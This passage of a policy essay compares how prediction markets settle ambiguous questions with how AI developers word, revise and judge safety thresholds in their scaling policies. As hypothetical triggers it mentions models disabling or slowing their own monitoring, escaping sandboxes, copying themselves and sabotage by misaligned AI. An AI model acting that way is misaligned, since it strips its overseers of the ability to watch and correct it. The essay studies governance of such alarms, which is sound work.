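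| The coast guard officer, under the 2018 question | No, if the captain was a civilian | Probably not | Not met |

The compromise gives a sensible answer to the bet. It leaves the Polymarket result alone, which disappoints readers but is fair to the traders who checked the rules. But nearly every answer in the second column depends on a condition, and someone who dislikes the result can dispute whether that condition was met. In the Manifold dispute over the 2024 problems, one trader thought the text plainly excluded them, while another read the same text and thought they should count. If the resolver also decides what counts as unclear, only the resolver's own restraint limits the use of intent.

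Drafters can reduce this problem by looking for unclear wording before anything happens. They could write a dozen borderline cases, give them to ten outsiders along with the condition, and see where the answers differ. If one reader in five would interpret a clause differently, the chance that none of the ten does so is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. Publishing the answers would make it harder for anyone to claim later that a disputed clause was clear. The test can only find problems that the chosen cases raise, and in 2022 probably nobody would have included a professor prompting a public model a few days after the contest.

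### What a purpose clause should be allowed to do

An alarm condition can still benefit from a sentence stating its purpose, if the drafters limit how much weight that sentence carries. They should write it at the same time as the condition and make it specific. For example, "This condition is meant to detect models that can disable their own monitoring" helps readers choose between two readings of "disable," whereas "This condition is meant to keep AI development safe" could be used to support either side of almost any argument.

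The clause should help a resolver choose between readings that the text allows, but it shouldn't cancel a result that meets the text. Otherwise, a company could always say "technically yes, but this isn't what we were worried about." If an event meets the condition but seems unimportant, the company should record that the condition was met and then argue openly for a smaller response. Christiano's advance note works this way, since the weakness of the 2025 gold medal affects how much he updates but not the result of the bet. The note would have been better if it had included a number.

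Purpose could carry a little more weight when an event fails the literal wording. Some requirements describe the event, and others only make it easier to verify. A gold-level score within the time limit describes what the AI did, while the open-source rule was mostly meant to let others check the result. In Google's case, the contest's own coordinators had graded the solutions, so the rule would have added little. An alarm condition could label each requirement by type and let a resolver waive a verification requirement if equally good evidence came from elsewhere. The resolver couldn't waive the time limit or lower the required score.

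This lopsided rule will cause some false alarms, and companies will be more reluctant to sign a condition whose purpose can count toward an alarm but not against one. The remedy is to list exclusions in advance, as the RAND question does with warning shots. A company that wants an exception for models instructed to attack their monitors as a test can write one before any model has done it. The company will miss some cases and then have to accept an alarm it thinks is silly, but scaling the response to the seriousness of the event would limit the burden.

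## Ambiguous and annulled outcomes

Sometimes it is unclear whether an event meets a condition, even after a resolver has considered the condition's wording and purpose. Forecasting platforms can then close the question without answering it. The people bound by an alarm condition cannot do this, because they will either respond to the event or not.

### How Metaculus declines to answer

Until April 2023, Metaculus resolved every unanswerable question as ambiguous. It now uses that outcome only when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls a question when the facts are clear but its wording doesn't fit them.

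One Metaculus question asked whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv before the end of 2022. Some clearly did, and Metaculus thought there were probably more than 100, but it found no firm evidence of the number and resolved the question as ambiguous. It couldn't keep the question open in case a clearer event happened later that year, because the fighting in February might already have met the condition. That ruled out No, so forecasters would have had every reason to predict Yes. On a Metaculus side question, 28 people had put the chance of an ambiguous resolution at 50 percent.

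Missing data can also make a question end as ambiguous. Metaculus' *What will the average cost of a ransomware kit be in 2022?* (2022) relied on a Microsoft report that stopped including the figure, and a search for another source found nothing. The question about the Loebner Prize, the lapsed chatbot contest, ended as ambiguous too.

Other questions fail because the writer didn't foresee what would happen. The definitions in Metaculus' *Will Russia order a general mobilization by January 1, 2023?* didn't properly cover the partial mobilization that Russia ordered. Metaculus would annul such a question today, but this one is officially ambiguous because it predates the split between the two outcomes.

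Metaculus' *When will an AI program be better than humans* (2021), which was about forecasting on Metaculus itself, had a similar weakness. It could have stayed open until the end of 2299, but Metaculus annulled it when the median forecast from 185 people was August 2032. The problem may have been that "humans" in the headline could mean the average user, all users combined, or the professionals Metaculus selects for their track records. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, AI models seemed close to the combined forecast in May 2026 but were still far behind the professionals. That comparison left out systems built specially for forecasting, so "an AI program" was unclear too.

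Metaculus also annuls questions when events overturn one of the writer's assumptions, stated or not, such as that an organization will provide information about an event. A probable AI example comes from its 2025 forecasting contest with Astral Codex Ten. Metaculus' *Will US residents be able to order Starbucks delivery* (2025) asked whether this would be possible through one of several major AI interfaces before 2026. Metaculus annulled it 20 days after it opened, when 1,298 people had made forecasts and the community put the chance at 75 percent. A week earlier, OpenAI had released Operator, its web-browsing agent. The writer may have assumed that a company would announce ordering as a feature, but an agent that can use any website might place orders without an announcement. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

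A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, who had liked the question more than any other that year, concluded that the hardest part is including all the necessary carve-outs. *Starbucks wants you to ask ChatGPT about what coffee to get* (Bove, 2026) reported in April that Starbucks was launching an app inside ChatGPT. That was too late for the question, and the official record doesn't show whether AI could do the job in 2025.

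Some questions can't practically be resolved as No. Metaculus' *Will any prediction market cause users to lose at least $1M* (2020) covered losses from hacking, scams and wrong resolutions. One credible report would have been enough for a Yes, but for a No, the administrators would have had to investigate the whole industry or treat a lack of headlines as proof. They resolved it as ambiguous.

If a question can only resolve Yes or be annulled, Metaculus's policy is to annul it even if the event clearly happens. Otherwise, forecasters would soon learn to predict Yes on every question of this type. A 99 percent forecast would earn about 99 points if the question resolved Yes and nothing if it were annulled. An honest forecast of 26 percent, the community's figure for the prediction-market question, would lose about 94 points or score nothing.

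Many alarm conditions can never resolve No, such as one that fires when any model tampers with its monitoring. Metaculus annuls questions with this property, but it would be absurd to discard an alarm condition for that reason after a confirmed incident. An alarm condition doesn't need a way to resolve No as long as nobody treats the absence of an alarm as proof of safety.

The distinction between ambiguous and annulled outcomes is useful. If the facts are unclear, someone should collect more evidence, but that won't help if the text is unclear, because then someone has to decide what it means.

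### Manifold's N/A and how people can abuse it

On Manifold, the creator of a market can resolve it as N/A, which reverses every trade. Even traders who predicted a price movement correctly and cashed out lose their profits. *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, an essay and poll by the Manifold user dreev, argues that creators should use N/A only as a last resort. If traders think a market is likely to be cancelled, they have less reason to do the research that makes its price accurate.

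A creator can also use N/A to cheat. Dreev imagines someone who opens a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets everything on Yes. The creator wins if aliens arrive, and otherwise points out that the question never said "extraterrestrial," lets an argument develop, and proposes N/A as the fair solution. A commenter describes a similar trick in which a trader notices an ambiguity, says nothing, bets on the more profitable reading, and demands N/A if the creator rules the other way.

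Dreev's rule of thumb is that resolving a question N/A may be fair if the ambiguity was equally likely to come up however the event turned out. An AI company judging its own alarm condition would usually fail this test. Its staff will study the word "seriously" after a sandbox escape, but not in a month when nothing happens, so the company would cancel the condition mostly when it may well have been met.

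N/A also distorts markets meant to guide a decision. Suppose you open a market on whether you'll be glad you bought a virtual reality headset, and resolve it as N/A if you don't buy one. A trader who thinks you'd regret it has little reason to bet on No. If the trader persuades you not to buy the headset, the bet is cancelled. If you buy it and like it, the trader loses. People who warn about an AI model are in a similar position. If the developer listens and withholds the model, nobody finds out whether the warning was right. If the developer releases it anyway and nothing goes wrong, the people who gave the warning look foolish.

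According to the essay, N/A is acceptable when the criteria provide for it in advance, as when an election market is cancelled if a candidate dies. In other unclear cases, the essay recommends that the creator instead resolve to a probability, such as 75 percent Yes. This keeps some of the information that a cancellation would lose.

### Did Cardi B perform?

In February 2026, the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket each had to settle bets on who had performed in Bad Bunny's Super Bowl halftime show. It was unclear whether Cardi B counted, because she appeared briefly, dancing and mouthing lyrics without a microphone. According to the law firm Steptoe, more than $47.3 million had been traded on Kalshi's market and over $10 million on Polymarket's.

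| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | $47.3 million | Over $10 million |
| Rule applied | Discretion to settle ambiguities the rules don't address | Live, in-person presence counts as performing |
| Outcome | 74 cents for No, 26 cents for Yes | Yes |

Kalshi's definition of performing excluded "dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments," which seems to favor No, but it was unclear whether she had sung. In Metaculus's terms, the Kalshi market was ambiguous rather than annulled, because the doubt was mainly about what had happened.

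Kalshi froze trading and paid both sides the last traded price. Someone who had paid 90 cents for No lost 16 cents per contract, and someone who had bought Yes for 5 cents gained 21. A trader who had backed Yes complained to the CFTC, Kalshi's regulator, and sought about $3,700. The CFTC distanced itself from the dispute, saying it doesn't write the platforms' rulebooks. Steptoe advises platforms to disclose in advance how they will handle ambiguities and to limit their own discretion.

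Kalshi had earlier followed its written rules in a market on whether student loan debt would be forgiven. The rules required forgiveness by law or executive order. The federal government used neither when it announced broad debt relief in August 2022, so people who had bet on Yes lost, even though they seemed to have predicted the news correctly. The Supreme Court struck the plan down the following June, before it had cancelled any debt, so No turned out to be the right answer to the question in the market's title as well, but for a reason unrelated to the rules. A default for unclear cases would not have helped, because the rules were clear. The traders complained that the title was broader than the rules.

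The same thing happened on Polymarket in January 2026, after US forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that a market on a US invasion resolved No because the rules required an offensive meant to establish control over territory. The post notes that Polymarket resolves about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi close to five thousand, so some disputes are inevitable. It also argues that rule writers "just can't specify every possible state of the world beforehand."

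A company with only a few alarm conditions can't rely on disputes being rare. Metaculus has annulled about 8 percent of its questions. If alarm conditions proved unusable at the same rate, and independently of one another, a policy with ten of them would have a 57 percent chance of containing at least one unusable condition.

### A cancelled alarm has the same effect as a No

When Metaculus annuls a question, forecasters lose the time they spent on it, but their scores do not change. This is fairer to them than a doubtful verdict, and the platform can leave the question unanswered because nobody has to act on the answer.

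Cancelling an alarm condition has the same effect as ruling that it wasn't met. If a company promises to pause training when a model disables its monitoring, then declares the condition unclear and cancels it, training continues. A policy that doesn't cover unclear cases has the same result, since the company will usually carry on until something makes it stop.

To decide whether No is a sensible default, compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *F* be the cost of responding when the condition was not met, and *M* the cost of failing to respond when it was. If *p* is the probability that the condition was met, responding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and not responding has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Responding is cheaper when

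*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed one does 9. The threshold for responding is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 percent. If there is a 30 percent chance that the condition was met, the expected harm is 0.7 from responding and 2.7 from doing nothing, so the company should respond even though the condition probably wasn't met.

*M* has to be the harm the response would have prevented minus the loss from responding. A response that prevents less harm therefore needs a higher threshold. If pausing causes a loss of 1 unit whether or not the alarm is real, and would prevent only half of a 10-unit harm, *M* is 4 and the threshold is 20 percent.

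The formula can also bring back the original dispute in another form. A company that thinks a missed alarm is as bad as a false one has a threshold of 50 percent, and a critic who thinks it is 99 times as bad has a threshold of 1 percent. They could agree that the chance is 30 percent and still disagree about whether to respond. The company may be arguing in good faith, because it bears the burden of a false alarm itself while most of the harm from a missed one falls on other people. If a false alarm did it 1 unit of harm, and it bore only 1 of the 9 units of harm from a missed alarm, its threshold would be 50 percent. An alarm condition should therefore state the threshold as a number, set before anyone knows which side it will favor.

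People will still argue about *p*, and if the doubt is about wording, more evidence won't settle it. An outside evaluator can estimate the chance that a model disabled its monitor, but it can't discover whether slowing the monitor down counts as "disabling" it. In such cases, the condition could use the share of independent readers who say the wording covers what happened. This measure is cruder, but a company can't set it by itself.

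### Choosing a default

When it is unclear whether an alarm condition has been met, the rules could count it as unmet, count it as met, refer the case to an outside panel with a deadline, or refer it and also require a provisional response while the panel deliberates. The table compares the expected costs of these options using the same values of *F* and *M*. It assumes that costs build up evenly over 90 days and that the panel rules correctly on day 30.

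| Default | 5% chance it was met | 30% chance it was met |
|---|---|---|
| Treat as not met (or cancel) | 0.45 | 2.70 |
| Refer and wait | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Refer and respond provisionally | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Treat as met | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Referring the case and waiting has the lowest expected loss at 5 percent, and responding while the panel deliberates has the lowest at 30 percent. The two options are equal at 10 percent, because a month of either mistake causes a third of the full loss. Treating the case as met never has the lowest expected loss here, because the panel always corrects a false alarm after a month.

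Real panels are slower and make mistakes. Stopping a training run may also be expensive on the first day, because idle computers still have to be paid for. If half of *F* falls on that day, a provisional response at 30 percent costs 0.47, still about half the cost of waiting.

If the deadline passes without a ruling, the condition should count as met. Otherwise, a company could delay the ruling by sending documents late, and the referral would in effect cancel the condition. Courts sometimes treat contracts similarly, reading an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it, which gives drafters a reason to write clearly. A company that expects to lose unclear cases will look for ambiguities before it publishes a condition, and will quickly hand over evidence that could show the condition was not met.

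If any complaint could make a case "unclear," a competitor or campaign group could abuse this arrangement by inventing doubts to halt a company's training. The provisional response should therefore begin only when a named evaluator puts the chance above the threshold and publishes its reasons.

Even honest use of a 10 percent threshold will produce many false alarms. Among cases right at the threshold, nine in ten will turn out not to have met the condition. After several pointless pauses, employees may treat the next one as a formality and executives may push to abolish the condition, so a real alarm may not get a proper response.

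The drafters can include this wear in *F*. If each false alarm does as much damage to people's willingness to respond as it does to the company's work, *F* rises from 1 to 2 and the threshold rises to 2 / 11, or about 18 percent. The provisional response can also be small, such as freezing the release of one model while research continues. The company should announce the condition as "unclear, under review" rather than "met," so that the public count of fired alarms includes only cases in which the condition was found to have been met or the deadline passed. Cancelling a condition also makes people less willing to respond, since employees who watch their company declare a condition unclear after a serious incident have little reason to take the remaining conditions seriously.

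## Changing the text after it has been published

A company that doesn't want to rule on an unclear condition can rewrite it. Forecasting platforms have rules about rewriting questions because writers often notice a gap only after people have started to forecast.

Metaculus discourages edits to open questions but sometimes makes them, and usually notes them in the question and in the comments. Staff mainly consider whether a change would be unfair to people who have already forecast. They are most willing to clarify a question that opened recently, because forecasters can then update with almost no effect on their scores. They may also clarify when two criteria conflict, or when the new text fills a gap without substantially changing the meaning. Metaculus has to resolve many other flawed questions as ambiguous or annulled.

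Metaculus is also harder to persuade when someone complains only after a question has closed. For an alarm condition, the equivalent of closing would be the day people learn of an event that might meet it. If a company first objects on that day that "disable" is vague, its preferred reading deserves less weight than one it published earlier, because it had months to raise the problem.

Resolutions can change too. Metaculus may reverse one that turns out to have been wrong given the information available at the time. Some questions, such as those about elections, resolve on early results and provide for a second resolution if the final count disagrees. An alarm condition about the pace of AI research needs such a rule even more, because benchmarks show a speedup only after the research behind it is finished. According to Zinner, Anthropic warned investors on October 26, 2026 that it might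 not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later, it added that this had happened in the past. A condition could therefore require a prompt verdict and a second one six months later, based on fuller data.

Polymarket usually leaves a live market's original rules in place and adds dated notes under the heading "Additional context." On Manifold, the market's creator can edit the description, and the site also appends dated, AI-written summaries of the creator's clarifying comments. Dated notes let a reader see what the rules were on the day of a trade, but they don't protect someone who bet on a different reading of the rules shortly before a note appeared.

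### Version numbers for criteria

The Technical AI Forecasting Resolution Dictionary is a glossary that question writers can share. Its *Guidelines* adopt Semantic Versioning, a software numbering standard that shows programmers whether an update will break what they have built. In version 2.4.1 of a program, 2 is the major version, 4 the minor version and 1 the patch. Developers raise the major number when an update is incompatible with earlier versions, the minor number when they add something that leaves existing uses working, and the patch number when they fix a bug. The dictionary has only reached version 0.3.0, and its maintainers warn that it isn't stable yet.

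Forecasters who use the dictionary add a tag with the release number. If they leave out the number, the latest stable release applies, and they accept the risk that a definition will change after they make their forecast. They use a "^" to mark any word whose meaning differs from the dictionary's. The maintainers also recommend linking to archived copies of web pages, so that later readers can see what forecasters saw.

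The guidelines don't explain what a major or minor change to a criterion would be, but the software meanings carry over fairly well. A criterion sorts possible events into those that clearly meet it, those that clearly don't, and those it leaves open. A patch, such as a spelling correction, doesn't move any event between these groups. A minor version only settles events that the old text left open. A major version changes the result for an event that the old text had settled, or makes that result doubtful.

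For example, a condition might fire if a model disables its monitor in at least 1 percent of test runs. Adding a note that slowing the monitor down counts as disabling it would create a minor version. Raising the figure to 2 percent would create a major version, because a result of 1.5 percent would no longer meet the condition. Replacing "1 percent" with "a significant share" would also create a major version, because people could then dispute results that the old text settled.

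A forecasting platform would call a minor version of an alarm condition a clarification and a major version a new question. The distinction works only if the change comes before the event. If testers have already caught a model slowing its monitor, adding a sentence about slowing decides that case, so readers should treat the addition as a ruling.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

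Anthropic publishes dates and reasons for its revisions, so its threshold for AI that automates AI research is a good one to trace. The 2023 policy did not have this threshold, but it had one for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own. Version 2.0 reduced that one to a checkpoint that prompts further testing. The table lists the later changes, mostly from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The last column is a judgment based on Metaculus's rules.

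| Version | Change to the threshold | Anthropic's reason | What a platform would call it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 15, 2024 | Added for AI that can significantly advance AI development | Progress could outpace the company's ability to evaluate risks | New question |
| 2.1, March 31, 2025 | Split into automating entry-level research and dramatically accelerating progress | To clarify which capabilities need stronger safeguards | Clarification of the trigger |
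| 3.0, February 24, 2026 | Entry-level threshold dropped; acceleration means two years of 2018–2024 progress in one | Preset levels were too ambiguous, and a lone pause could make the world less safe | New question |
| 3.1, April 2, 2026 | "Progress" means AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity | Readers had noticed both meanings | Clarification |
| 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Steady or slowing progress doesn't count, even if AI is sustaining it | The threshold should capture the onset of dramatic self-improvement | Probably a new question |

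The April change is close to a textbook clarification. The text was 37 days old, readers had found two meanings in it, and Anthropic chose the one that fits the word "progress" better. But the choice made the threshold much harder to meet. Cotra estimates that researchers have to work far more than twice as fast to double the pace of AI progress, because growth in computing power also drives progress. Algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If experiments depend equally on labor and computing power, labor has to speed up by the square of that, about four to nine times. Allowing for easy discoveries running out, Cotra's rough figure for today is ten, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. If the threshold had meant doubling researchers' productivity, the company would probably have crossed it well before November.

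On its website, Anthropic called the April updates minor and said that neither significantly changed the substance. In the policy's changelog, it called them mostly clarifications but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the definition.

The July change is harder to classify. Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' progress in one. If AI systems improved ninefold a year before AI contributed much, doubling the rate would mean improving 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Suppose human researchers then run short of ideas, so that annual improvement would fall to threefold without AI, but AI keeps it at ninefold. AI would have doubled the rate compared with progress without AI, since 3 × 3 = 9, but this would not meet the threshold under the July wording because progress is no faster than it used to be. Anthropic argues that such a trend might continue rather than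 speed up.

That argument is reasonable, because the July change is technically a minor version if the April text left this case open. But the change rules out a whole class of events three months after the previous wording, and Anthropic calls it a revision, so Metaculus would probably hesitate to make such a change to a live question. It took effect one week before July 15, and METR later found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold as of that date. Nothing suggests that the exclusion affected that finding, because progress was speeding up. The July version was still in force when Anthropic determined on November 10 that it had met the threshold, and no later version seems to have appeared by early December.

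A company can also keep the trigger and change the response. Forecasting platforms have no rule for this because their questions don't include a response. Under the older policy, Anthropic had to write a case explaining how it had mitigated the risk of models pursuing their own goals once it crossed the entry-level threshold. The current policy separates the company's plans, such as logging all critical AI development work, from stricter recommendations that it won't promise to follow alone. The company commits to delaying development mainly in situations that depend on its competitors. For example, it would delay if it had clear evidence that nobody else would soon build an equally capable model, but only while it believed it had a significant lead. Someone who relied on the 2023 pause promise now has a different alarm condition, even where the trigger sounds the same.

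### OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks

OpenAI has revised its Preparedness Framework less often. The first version, from December 2023, graded models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in several categories, including cybersecurity. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated April 15 and keeps only High and Critical. The lower grades hadn't restricted releases, but they had given outsiders some idea of how close a model was to the higher ones. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it wanted a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently minimizing them.

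The consequences of a High grade changed as well. OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk, according to Fortune (2025). It would now consider releasing a high-risk model with appropriate safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old grade that governed release was given after safeguards, so a model with dangerous abilities could already be released if its safeguards lowered its grade to Medium. Even so, the answer to "Will OpenAI release a model it rates High?" would have changed from almost certainly No to probably Yes, and a platform would have to treat it as a new question. The clause about rivals would also need a new question, because the outcome now depends partly on what another company does.

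In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong user found the new structure more sensible but worried about the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity. The user also argued that the framework committed OpenAI to little, because it didn't specify how confident the company had to be in its safeguards.

OpenAI came up against the Critical threshold sixteen months later. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), it reported that, based on expert assessments and tests of its upcoming Astra model, it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities." OpenAI doesn't seem to have changed the framework between April 2025 and that announcement, so there is no sign that it moved the threshold as its models approached. By making the announcement without waiting for proof, it also resolved the doubt in favor of caution. But stable wording doesn't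 guarantee much of a delay, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra 27 days after the announcement.

A company can also change a term's meaning by publishing a second document. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a separate framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements. *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that the company's older framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic uses the phrase in its plain meaning and leaves legal definitions to separate documents. A reader who sees "catastrophic risk" quoted in the news can't tell which definition applies. The dictionary's "^" mark, or a version number beside the phrase, would fix this with almost no effort.

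### Why companies revise, and why readers should worry

Early thresholds were often guesses. Anthropic says it set its first threshold for self-copying models while it was still learning about the threats. A year later, it decided that reaching that threshold didn't justify the safeguards it triggered. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve them first. If Anthropic had kept the 2023 text, it might have spent months responding to a false alarm or running outdated tests.

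Companies can also clarify a requirement and loosen it in the same revision. In 2024, Anthropic reported finishing a round of evaluations three days after its policy's three-month interval ended. The new policy clarified how to measure the interval, which had been ambiguous, and extended it to six months. Anthropic said it extended the interval because short deadlines led to rushed tests, which may well be true. A forecasting platform might accept the clarification on a live question, but probably not the extension.

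The timing of Anthropic's revisions strengthens the case against revision. Anthropic changed its research threshold three times between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and declared it met four months later. The February rewrite removed the entry-level threshold just as Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached it, though it kept a separate threshold for the underlying worry, sabotage by misaligned AI.

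A company trying to escape its commitments would make changes at about this time, but so would an honest one, because few people check the wording of a threshold that seems years away. The direction of the changes is slightly more informative, since all three removed a threshold or chose a reading that was harder to meet. If honest corrections were equally likely to go either way, all three would go this way one time in eight. That figure overstates the evidence, because the changes may all follow from a single view of what the threshold is for. On the other hand, Anthropic declared the threshold met based on a forecast, when it could have waited for more data.

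### Judging the old text beside the new one

The company could treat a revised condition as a new question and keep the old one open, so readers wouldn't need to guess at its motives. At each assessment, it would apply both versions to the same evidence and publish both results. Any difference between the results would show what the revision had changed in practice.

METR and Anthropic already do parts of this. In May 2026, METR (2026) published two reviews of an Anthropic report together, one of the original and one that anticipated Anthropic's planned changes, with an appendix explaining the differences. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the dated original wording of safety goals that the company has completed or meaningfully modified. Anthropic also posts marked-up comparisons of most small revisions to its scaling policy, though not of the two largest rewrites,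 versions 2.0 and 3.0. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on thresholds that changed since the previous report. Reporting the result under the old wording as well would often take no more than a paragraph.

The company should also apply the new text to its current models on the day it publishes the change. Metaculus once asked whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations, then found that Facebook had done so before the question opened. A revised alarm condition could have the opposite flaw if the same model met the old text but does not meet the new one.

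Publishing two results doesn't settle which one the company has to act on. One solution is a notice period, during which the old text still determines the company's response. Anthropic currently promises to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so there may be no notice. With six months' notice, the May version of the threshold would have been in force on November 10, 2026. That version included the April clarification but not the July exclusion. With twelve months' notice, the 2025 version would have been in force, including the entry-level threshold and its obligations.

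Only changes that make an alarm less likely need the delay. If a revision only adds events that meet the condition, it can take effect immediately. A company could then tighten a threshold overnight but would have to announce any loosening well before needing it.

Keeping old versions of a threshold in force has drawbacks. After five changes there would be several versions to judge, so the company might apply only the current one and the one in force a year earlier. Some old tests will no longer be possible to run, and the company should say so instead of reporting "not met." With two results, supporters and critics can each quote the one they prefer. A faulty threshold would also stay in force for months after everyone had agreed it was faulty, which could cause a pointless pause. The company could limit the harm by attaching a smaller response to the old version, such as an outside review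 before the next model's release. If it could waive the old version whenever it judged that version faulty, the notice period would offer no protection.

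## Who decides, and how disputes are settled

Someone has to apply whichever version of a condition is in force. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve a question. An administrator reads the criteria, checks the named source and declares the outcome, and users who disagree can flag the question. The work is usually quick. Bosse and colleagues hired an expert forecaster to resolve 100 questions carefully, and each took 13 minutes on average. The administrators have no obvious reason to prefer Yes or No, which probably matters more than expertise when the answer is a published figure.

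Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council for questions that it thinks could be in the top 1 percent by impact. A council is a person or group, named in the resolution criteria, who can choose the outcome that best fits those criteria. If a member is unavailable, Metaculus may pick a replacement. The weakly general AI question similarly has its author and two experts he chooses vote on contested results. A council makes an ambiguous outcome less likely because someone has the authority to decide, but forecasters then have to predict the council's opinion as well as the event. Naming the judges early would stop a company from looking for a sympathetic expert after an alarm, but a company that could also choose the replacements would regain much of that freedom.

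On Manifold, whoever opened a market resolves it, and may have bet on it. Some creators promise not to trade. The Olympiad market avoided this conflict of interest by relying on an acknowledgment from either party to the original bet. Creators know what they meant, which helps when the text is unclear, but nobody else can check what they meant. A company that judges its own safety policy is in a similar position, except that Manifold users can look at how a creator resolved earlier markets before betting. A company has usually judged few alarm conditions, so outsiders have little record to go on.

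Kalshi resolves its markets itself. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes an operations team that checks outcomes against the sources named in each contract, and an Outcome Review Committee that decides ambiguous cases. Kota finds the process fast and accountable, but everyone has to trust one company. Kalshi also writes the rules, so its committee interprets wording that Kalshi itself left unclear. An unhappy trader can complain to the regulator, which did not intervene in the Cardi B settlement.

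### Polymarket's token holders

Polymarket leaves most of its decisions to UMA, a separate system that settles disputes by a vote among the holders of its digital token. UMA is an "optimistic oracle." An oracle supplies a blockchain with facts from the outside world, and this one is optimistic because it accepts an answer unless somebody objects. According to Polymarket, the procedure works like this:

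1. When the outcome seems clear, a proposer names it and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the answer by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the answer stands and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
3. A dispute starts a new round, with a new proposal and another chance to object.
4. If someone disputes the new proposal too, the question goes to UMA's token holders. They debate the evidence on the chat service Discord for 24 to 48 hours and then vote for about 48 hours.

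A question that goes to a vote takes four to six days in all to settle. According to another Polymarket help page, a proposer who wins the vote also receives half of the disputer's bond. If a winning disputer receives the same share, a dispute risks $750 to gain $375, so it pays only for someone who is at least two-thirds sure of winning. This risk discourages careless objections, but it does little to deter a trader with $100,000 at stake in the market, for whom even a 1 percent chance of changing the result is worth $1,000.

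Until 2025, anyone could propose an answer. Newcomers often got it wrong, and UMA noticed that people sometimes encouraged them to propose in order to dispute their answers and profit. In July 2025, *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) proposed a version of the system that Polymarket would manage, with disputes still going to UMA's voters. UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) set the first limits, which required at least 20 proposals in the previous three months and accuracy above 95 percent. Only 37 addresses (blockchain accounts) qualified. They had made 96 percent of the proposals and were 99.7 percent accurate, compared with 85.8 percent for everyone else. The other proposers therefore made roughly two-thirds of the mistakes with only 4 percent of the proposals. The comparison slightly favors the approved group, because UMA selected it using the same three months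 of results.

UMA soon relaxed the requirement to five proposals in six months, and by November the list had 177 addresses. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reported that disputes fell by 68 percent and incorrect proposals by 59 percent in the first month, though it compared only one month with another. Polymarket's help page still says anyone can propose, but Polymarket Guide's *Whitelist* explains that most markets accept proposals only from approved addresses. Anyone can still dispute a proposal, but Risk Labs manages the list of proposers and, according to UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*, can change the criteria at its discretion.

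Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed the procedure from blockchain records through November 2025. People disputed 1,604 of 159,447 proposals, or about 1 percent. Only 253 of those disputes came in a later round, after the question had gone back for a new proposal. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, counted markets instead of proposals and found disputes in 558 of about 140,000, or 0.4 percent. Their rate is lower partly because their total included markets that were still open. The disputed markets had $972 million in trading volume.

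A low dispute rate suggests that most questions are easy, but it doesn't show that the undisputed answers are right, because nobody disputes an error they haven't noticed. On Polymarket's newest contracts, a single address made 45 percent of the proposals in November 2025, and five addresses made 71 percent. Nechepurenko found that the disputes were more spread out, with 39 addresses filing 64 of them. So a few specialists supply most of the answers, and a wider group checks them. This works because the evidence is usually public, so anyone who suspects a mistake can check it.

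### A mineral deal and a suit

In March 2025, Polymarket had a market on whether Ukraine would agree to President Trump's mineral deal before April. It resolved Yes, although the two countries did not sign a deal until April 30. Press reports put the trading volume at about $7 million and attributed about a quarter of the votes to one large holder. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets, cites the market in its discussion of how token voting can go wrong. The UMA token holders who vote on disputes lose tokens if they are on the losing side, so each has a reason to vote as they expect the others to. Usually that means voting for the true answer, because it is the obvious one to agree on. But if a large holder visibly backs a wrong answer early, other voters may be afraid to vote against it.

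The survey found that the top five wallets controlled 45.6 percent of the votes and the top 13 more than 65 percent, which is enough to decide a result. Kota describes the ballot as sealed until everyone has voted, which should make it harder for voters to copy a large holder. But if no answer reaches 65 percent, the vote goes to another round, and voters then know how the large holders voted. According to Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, an unofficial archive of UMA decisions, the result often follows a large holder who switches sides between rounds.

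That summer, people traded over $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit between May 22 and June 30. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called it a suit, and others objected that the pieces didn't match or that he wore no tie. Traders proposed and disputed both answers, and the token holders settled on No. Many traders protested that the judgment was subjective and that a few people controlled the vote. Wen and colleagues report that UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, denied that anyone had manipulated it.

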